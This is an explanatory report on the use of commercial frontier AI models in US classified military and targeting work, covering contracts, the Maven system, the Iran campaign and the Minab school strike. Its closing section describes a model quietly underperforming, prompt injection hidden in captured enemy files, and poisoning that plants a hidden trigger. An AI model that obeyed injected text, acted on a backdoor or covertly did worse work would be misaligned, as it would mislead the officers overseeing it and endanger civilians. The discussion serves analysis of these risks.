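# Should militaries use commercial frontier AI models in classified and warfighting roles?

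## How did commercial AI models enter classified military work?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This report concerns commercial ones, which companies sell to businesses, the public and governments: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Since 2024 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) has run such models on classified networks, which are government computer systems that hold secret or top-secret information and are cut off from the public internet. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an article on the news site The Intercept, cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification".

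Governments have to decide whether a model built for the open market should summarise intelligence, plan operations or propose targets. In each of these tasks the model is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Few people object to the military using a model for office work such as filling in travel forms, where a mistake does little harm. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A frontier model that suggests a building to strike is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person really makes the choice. How real that choice is depends on how much time the person has and what other information they can check.

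Much of the decision support runs through one product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and manages targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Commercial models entered classified work largely as components of this and similar software, well before the Pentagon had signed classified-network agreements with most of the AI laboratories.

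### How a model gets onto a classified network

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 goes up to secret. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A version of a model needs approval for the level at which it will work, and approval can be slow. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's unclassified portal on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Staff got it on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the release. The wait was nearly seven months for Level 5 alone, though some of that time may have been spent on contract terms.

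Someone then has to host the model. When a member of the public asks ChatGPT a question, the question travels over the internet to servers that OpenAI uses. That cannot happen on a network with no internet connection, so a copy of the model has to run inside the network, in data centres that a cloud company operates for the government. For Claude, that company was Amazon Web Services.

A model in a secure data centre is of limited use on its own because its training doesn't cover recent drone footage or intercepts. A contractor's software finds the relevant records, passes them to the model with the user's question, and displays the answer alongside maps and reports. Anthropic made Claude available this way in late 2024, on a Palantir platform cleared up to the secret level, according to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety*. An officer using Maven therefore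 reached Anthropic's model through Palantir's software.

Military use of these models differs most from civilian use in how they are updated. A company can change its public chatbot overnight without telling anyone, but a copy on an isolated network stays the same until someone brings in a new version, which the Pentagon can test before using. The military can also replace one company's model with another's, though this takes time. In September 2026, about half a year after the order to remove Claude, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

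Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once they are deployed, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military operations, but the claim fits the way the system is built. It also fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News, which was that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

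OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which its models run only in the cloud and not "at the edge", meaning on a drone or another device in the field. OpenAI says it keeps its own "safety stack" (the filters and monitors around a model) running and that staff with security clearances remain "in the loop". How much a maker can see of its models' use therefore depends partly on what the company negotiates. It is hard to judge from outside what OpenAI's staff see in practice, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract before releasing it.

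### The companies change their rules, 2018–2025

Google left the programme that gave Maven its name six years before Claude reached a secret network. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, using machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, in which it pledged not to work on weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance that violates international norms.

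For some years that was roughly the accepted position in the industry. OpenAI's usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its models, banned "military and warfare" use outright. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted those words, which made intelligence, planning and cyber defence work possible. The written policy still banned using its models to develop or use weapons.

The rest moved quickly, much of it within five weeks at the end of that year:

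- On 4 November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, an exception to its own ban on military use. Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so Meta was granting permission more than access.
- On the same day Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama that it had trained further on military doctrine and the law of war, for planning and intelligence work.
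- On 7 November Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced the partnership that took Claude to Level 6.
- On 4 December OpenAI joined with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. This came nearer to the use of force than anything OpenAI had agreed to before, although the targets were aircraft without crews.

Google followed on 4 February 2025 by removing the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In March, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a project to help plan operations using AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

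The change of president doesn't explain these decisions very well, because most of them came before Donald Trump returned to office. OpenAI dropped its ban a year earlier, and Meta, Anthropic and Scale AI made their announcements while Joe Biden was still president. Only Google reversed its position afterwards.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies, but Microsoft did so as the cloud provider, so Amodei's claim can still hold among AI laboratories. By February 2026, he writes, national security agencies were using Claude extensively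 for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

### What Washington asked for

In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, two weeks before the Palantir partnership, President Biden directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster. An accompanying framework barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also barred them from relying on AI to estimate the civilian harm of a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight, and from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on a model's output without warning the reader.

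Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued the push for adoption. It proposed a virtual proving ground for military AI and autonomous systems, and agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It included no comparable list of forbidden uses.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, went further in the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026. He called for an "AI-first" force and set out seven projects covering warfighting, intelligence and enterprise (administrative) operations. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, an ambitious target compared with the seven months ChatGPT took to reach the unclassified portal. He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts within 180 days. Such a term lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, with no further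 limits set by the company. Under Biden, officials had kept a list of prohibitions beyond those in law, and the laboratories' usage policies had added more. Anthropic refused to accept the new term, and the Pentagon excluded it.

### The 2025 contracts and what the papers show

By the time of that strategy, the Pentagon already had direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), awarded them on 14 July 2025. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government may spend under the contract, and actual payments can be far lower. In its announcement, the CDAO (2025) spoke of developing "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". It also mentioned that models were already embedded in Maven and other Pentagon data platforms, so the contracts expanded an existing practice.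 Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not say which missions the work would support.

More than a year later, in September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The Intercept also found that the deals went well beyond the sale of software. All four included an information-sharing provision that allowed the companies to receive briefings on military operations and threats, Pentagon plans for adopting AI, and test datasets built around military tasks. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment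 on its AI strategy. Google was also to report on the AI tactics of America's adversaries.

All four companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, in which engineers, policy experts and officials play through a scenario, and to supply "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their own next models might bring. The Pentagon reasoned that the laboratories know best what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest, since each company is judging the risks of its own product. Nobody outside a laboratory has seen its unreleased models, so its forecasts are useful as an early warning, but they are a poor substitute for independent testing.

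OpenAI's deal to put its models on classified networks also provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff use the system, under a contract amendment dated 27 February 2026. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region of the world. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, told The Intercept that the AI laboratories were far more closely integrated with the Pentagon than people had understood.

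The papers are contracts, so they record what the parties promised, not what anyone then did. Later versions add deliverables whose descriptions the government blacked out. Of the agreements for classified networks, only OpenAI's is public so far. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI papers, but that means little until the government releases those companies' classified-network agreements.

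It has also become harder to find out who is responsible inside the Pentagon. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office's redesigned website names only its two top officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven programme, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

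### The May 2026 agreements and GenAI.mil

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The companies are OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia, and Reflection, a young company that Nvidia backs. They include both model makers and suppliers of chips and data centres. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions drawing data together and helping "warfighter decision-making". Officials also wanted to avoid depending on any single supplier. Michael said it had been irresponsible for the Pentagon to rely on one partner, plainly referring to Anthropic.

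A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much money was involved. In July, Senator Warren's office responded to the agreements with its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which addressed the possible misuse of the tools and what Congress and the public learn about their use.

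The Pentagon publishes far more about GenAI.mil, the portal that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 with Level 5 approval, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI's version is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. This is all office work, but most service members first encounter a frontier model through the portal.

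GenAI.mil's published user figures are inconsistent. The portal passed one million unique users in two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the May release gave a figure of over 1.3 million. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), but he was almost certainly counting everyone who had ever tried the portal. On 22 September, his deputy James Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. The officials may have been counting different things, such as accounts and people. Mazol's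 figures are more informative because they separate those who have tried the portal from those who rely on it. By his count, more than half of the workforce has used it and about one person in six uses it heavily.

The claims about agents are also hard to reconcile. In the May release the Pentagon said that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them through the portal. In September an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they could not build agents there or connect the portal to an email inbox. Access may vary across the department. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, worried that the department lacks the computing capacity to put AI into everything. The expansion is going ahead anyway. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks, and into the special access programmes that hold its most closely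 guarded projects.

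## What military advantage do the models bring?

The argument for putting frontier models on secret networks is roughly that the models make military work faster or better, that rivals will use them whatever the United States does, and that private companies build the best ones, so a military that insists on building its own will fall behind. On this view, a democracy should therefore buy from those companies. The best-known advocates emphasize different parts of the argument, and the evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

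### Who makes the argument

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley has a duty to use its engineering talent to defend the West, because it grew up on government research money before drifting into consumer apps. This is a reason for engineers to take military work, but it isn't evidence that the work helps.

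Alexandr Wang bases his case on a contest with China. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, the company bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling President Trump that America must win this "AI war". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, makes a broader case about competition between states. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created. In 2021, the commission concluded that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted the military to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue the commission's work.

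Dario Amodei supports military use of AI by democracies, but with limits. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. If the reason for arming a country is that it is a democracy, helping it conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens undermines that reason.

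Karp, Wang and Amodei were each running a company that sold to the Pentagon when they wrote, and Schmidt has invested in defence technology. Their financial interest is a good reason to look for measurements made by someone else, although it doesn't make them wrong.

### The Army's experiment with Maven

The most cited measurement comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. They started with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets.

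The corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of the targeting cell that ran time-critical strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American history.

Probasco's team arrived at the hundredfold saving in people by interviewing current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and by watching one development exercise. They were studying how the Army built the software, and they deliberately left out operational details. They give no times, hit rates or error rates for the comparison, so a reader can't tell what "match" means. The 2003 cell also faced an enemy who was hiding and shooting back. The study is decent evidence that Maven saves a lot of labour in passing targets from one desk to the next, but it provides almost no evidence about whether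 the targets are right.

Very little of that gain can have come from frontier models. Probasco credits computer vision, which marks objects in satellite and drone images, and workflow software, which carries a request up the chain of command and down to a firing unit. The interviews ended nine months before Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was going onto secret networks. Much of the benefit came from ending drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has put the time analysts once spent gathering data at 97%, with 3% left for analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

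There is one estimate of how much the language models themselves contribute. CSIS cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. An opinion piece in Rudaw gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day with language models, compared with fewer than 100 before any AI. This is probably the same estimate in another form, since a tenfold gain followed by a fivefold gain would turn 100 targets a day into 5,000.

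Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a much larger claim. He said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and one person two weeks in 2026. By that account, the work now takes between 650 and 1,300 times fewer person-hours. Sankar's company sells the product, and nobody has published the records behind his figure or the official's.

The uses of the language models are fairly clear. Some let an analyst question the data in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, and draft possible courses of action. Others help with paperwork, such as finding the rule on whether a document can be shared with an ally. These uses could plausibly save hours.

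Maven was less accurate than human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 that Military Times reported. It identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures describe older computer vision, which has probably improved since, but they show that a system can be far faster than people and still be worse at the task. The soldiers in Probasco's study knew this and switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop.

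The Army hoped a commander's staff could make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A cell of 20 people could spend 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision.

### Iran, 2026: how fast, and with what result

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test with frontier models in the system. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 2,000 within the first week. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes by the eleventh day, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 at about one month.

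Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that a human always made the final decision on what to strike. He also described the campaign's opening as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile if they measure the same thing, because the 2003 planners reached about half the scale without Maven. The most likely explanation is that AI cut the labour of preparing targets far more than it raised the number of bombs dropped, which is also limited by aircraft, missiles and crews.

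The count of targets struck is also a poor measure of how many the software found. The United States had compiled a list of Iranian sites over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and military lawyers had reviewed it. A good share of the first day's targets must have come from that list. The pace then fell, averaging roughly 500 targets a day over the first eleven days and 400 a day for the rest of the month.

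Reports of Claude's part in this vary with how closely the writer looked, and no public account separates what Claude contributed from what the databases, computer vision and ranking software did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude to identify targets, assess intelligence and simulate battles. The Washington Post, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that Maven, which includes Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One (2026) warned against treating the chatbot as the targeter, since it was one part of a larger system.

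After nine months, the strikes have not produced a victory. O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Sources cited by Axios said Cooper had told Washington in July that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

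Feldstein is right that striking targets quickly is different from winning a war. The Iran campaign shows that a military can work through a target list at great speed and then find that hitting those targets was not enough to win. But software can do its job well in a campaign with unreachable aims, and it would be unfair to blame it for the war plan. Speed also has uses that the number of targets struck doesn't capture, such as hitting a mobile missile launcher before it drives away. There is no public count of how often Maven made that difference in Iran.

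### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children; Iranian state media gave a total of 168. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards compound. In September, a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If that is right, the error was in the choice of target.

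The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what is known of it comes from leaks. The leaked accounts agree that the error began with outdated data. Officers at Central Command used this data, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, to make the coordinates, according to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported in March and Futurism summarised. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because it was in a system that was not connected to the main database.

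The leaks diverge on AI:

- In March, Semafor's sources said that people were to blame. The compound was a fixed target, picked in advance, while AI mostly helps with unknown or moving ones.
- In July, three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.
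- In September, American media reported that investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, according to a Chinese summary of that reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.
- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

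These accounts may all be true. People could have put the compound on a list years ago, and Maven could have later retrieved and recommended it. Staff may have dismissed a general warning that a file was old while counting on a specific alert that the building was now a school. But nothing published shows that Claude, or any language model, produced the recommendation. No one has established that AI was responsible for bombing the school, or that it had nothing to do with it.

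The argument from advantage is weaker if faster targeting made the mistake more likely. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, thinks faster targeting can have that effect. He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies the existing process "can speed up that type of error". Lawfare published a related argument that the fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, and that the Pentagon already has the tools to use AI with less harm.

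There is also a case for more AI here. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. Software that compared every old entry with recent images might have caught the error. No team of analysts can recheck thousands of sites by hand in a few days. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Nobody has released a count of the errors the new checks have caught, so it is unknown whether they work.

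### How much the companies' lead is worth

No military has built a general-purpose model that matches the best commercial ones, so companies do lead. Maven's history also supports this claim. At least 21 private companies worked on the version Probasco studied, building and testing it in 90-day rounds, and some took on work at a loss. Yet she judged the achievement perhaps more organisational than technical. Army officers set the goals, and company engineers sat beside soldiers to learn what annoyed them.

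A better model alone may therefore help less than its buyers hope. In September 2026 a US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This twelvefold gap is one person's estimate for unspecified office tasks. The official, who could not build agents on GenAI.mil, blamed such limits for the gap. If the official is right, the Pentagon bought access to frontier models but lost most of the benefit because of limits in its own systems.

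Another official described a rule that nobody on the team may bring in work that has not been through AI at least once. The aim was to make people learn. Such orders mean that the usage figures officials offer as proof of usefulness partly measure obedience.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He gave no test results, and he had a strong reason to praise the replacements because he oversaw the switch from Anthropic's model. The Pentagon changed the model inside a working targeting system during the confrontation with Iran but missed the chance to learn from the change. A comparison of speed and errors before and after would be better evidence of what a frontier model adds than any figure now public.

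Michael also said that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". If so, the military has good reason to keep its ability to switch suppliers, and less reason to accept whatever terms any one company sets.

### China's use of commercial models

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is interested in these models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small and already dated model, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta banned military use of Llama, but the ban did not stop them because the model's weights are publicly available.

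Chinese models have since reduced the PLA's need for American ones. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose models are also open-weight, appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related defence firms. That October, Reuters reported that the state-owned manufacturer Norinco had said one of its military vehicles ran on DeepSeek. It also reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours.

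That would be a speed-up of 3,600 times, but it deserves the same treatment as Sankar's figure, because the developers supplied it and it doesn't measure how good the assessments were. Tenders show what an army wants to buy and research papers show what someone got working once, but neither shows that a unit relies on the system or fights better with it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that rivals will use commercial models, but it doesn't establish whether they gain an advantage from them.

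The argument depends on the second claim. China's adoption is a reason for America to hurry if the models help commanders decide well, but not if they mostly help commanders reach poor decisions sooner. A war with Iran also doesn't show what would happen in a war with China, where far more of the targets would move and shoot back, and where saving minutes might matter more.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the AI labs' forecasts offer little evidence and focus on risks that suit the labs, including "a purported AI arms race". The labs do profit from fear of such a race, though ChatBIT and the tenders suggest that they didn't invent the race itself.

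### What people worried about AI risk reply

Some of the sharpest disagreement is among people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many of them belong to or receive funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good.

One camp holds that arming democracies with AI feeds a race that nobody can win. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to Amodei's coalition proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that being first to build AI more capable than people is no victory if nobody knows how to control it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman started from the hawks' own assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argued that a rival about to lose the race would then have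 a strong motive to attack before it is over. Schmidt and Wang themselves came close to this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They warned that a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence should expect sabotage.

The other camp wants to take part in decisions about AI. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that working at the frontier would help it influence policy and industry norms. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder close to effective altruism, gave $55 million in 2019 to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises US policymakers on AI. Probasco's study of Maven came from the center.

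The racing objection applies most strongly to Wang's call to win an "AI war", and less to a model that summarises intercepts for Central Command. Contracts capped at $200 million are small compared with what the laboratories earn from businesses, so military sales probably do little to speed up research directly. The political effect could be larger, because a government that fights with frontier models will be slower to agree to any limit on building them.

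Anthropic had about as much influence as a supplier could hope for in early 2026, when Maven's language tools ran on its model. The Pentagon still replaced Anthropic after it refused the "any lawful use" term.

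## Are the models reliable and secure enough for war?

The Pentagon has published no error rates for frontier models doing intelligence or targeting work. The available evidence comes from civilian tests, laboratory experiments and simulated wars, and how well it applies to military use depends on the task.

### One targeting summary, from raw reports to approval

Suppose a staff officer wants a one-page summary of the intelligence on a warehouse that may hold enemy drones. The software finds a nine-day-old satellite image, a translated phone intercept, an informant's report and files from a captured laptop. The model reads them and drafts the page. An analyst checks the draft, a military lawyer reviews it, and a commander approves or rejects a strike on the warehouse.

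The draft may contain a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The informant wrote that trucks came "some nights", but the draft has military trucks arriving every night and cites the intercept, which doesn't mention trucks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that training and common benchmarks reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on a hard test of short factual questions. The older model got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer one got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Both models are now old, and a model with the records in front of it should do much better. The comparison still shows why a buyer should ask how often a model is wrong as well as how often it is right.

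An enemy who expects the Americans to feed files from the captured laptop to a model could plant text in one of them telling the model to leave out the clinic next door. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. It works because the model receives the officer's request and the captured text together, and can't reliably tell instructions from evidence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against injection and similar tricks, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Cutting a network off from the internet offers limited protection, because intelligence work consists largely of bringing enemy material inside.

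Someone may also have tampered with the model before the officer used it. Companies train models on huge amounts of web text, which anyone can add to. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are far larger, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could make a frontier model play down the presence of civilians whenever a certain town is mentioned. Nobody has publicly shown such sabotage in a military system. But it would be hard to detect, because the model would behave normally in any test that lacked the trigger.

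Finally, the draft reaches an analyst with 40 others to review. It reads well and cites its sources, but checking it properly means opening all four records. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. If it leads the analyst to approve the draft without checking the records, the lawyer and the commander see a colleague's approval, and all three sign a draft that nobody has properly checked.

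### How much reviewers would have to catch

Suppose each summary makes 20 factual claims and the model gets 99.9% of them right. The chance that a summary contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A staff that reads 1,000 summaries would encounter about 20 with false claims.

| Share of flawed summaries that reviewers catch | Flawed summaries approved, on average | Chance that none gets through |
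|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 2 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.5% | 0.1 | 90% |

Many false claims would be harmless, so there would be fewer wrong strikes than flawed summaries. Human analysts make mistakes too, and a fair test would compare the model with people writing the same summaries by hand. But the calculation treats each mistake as independent, and a poisoned model or an out-of-date database would cause the same error in many summaries. The Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour would also give each person in a 20-person cell only 72 seconds per decision, or less than four seconds per claim.

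In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Each person saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds apiece. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human teammate and could change their answer. Among people with the least background in AI, about 20% of answers changed after AI advice. The figure peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that people rely on AI most when they know a little about it. GenAI.mil has probably given many service members that level of knowledge.

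Soldiers may do better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%.

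The cadets resisted bad advice about 92% of the time, close to the 90% row in the table. But the task made bad advice easier to resist, because they had looked at the aircraft and decided what it was before seeing the advice, and the picture contained everything they needed. The analyst with the warehouse summary, by contrast, sees the model's version first. The cadets were also better at the task than the public, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52%, although the statistical model adjusts for this.

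Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it is if the adviser really was tested that way. If the Pentagon tells its officers that a model has passed thorough tests when it hasn't, their training will make them more likely to follow the model's mistakes.

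Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, an error that can kill people too. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew decided otherwise and shot it down. Teaching officers only to distrust the model would therefore be a mistake.

### When a model does worse work and doesn't say so

A model could also perform below its ability without disclosing that it is doing so. Companies train their public models to refuse some violent or dangerous requests, and many military requests look similar. A model might answer such a request poorly instead of refusing it.

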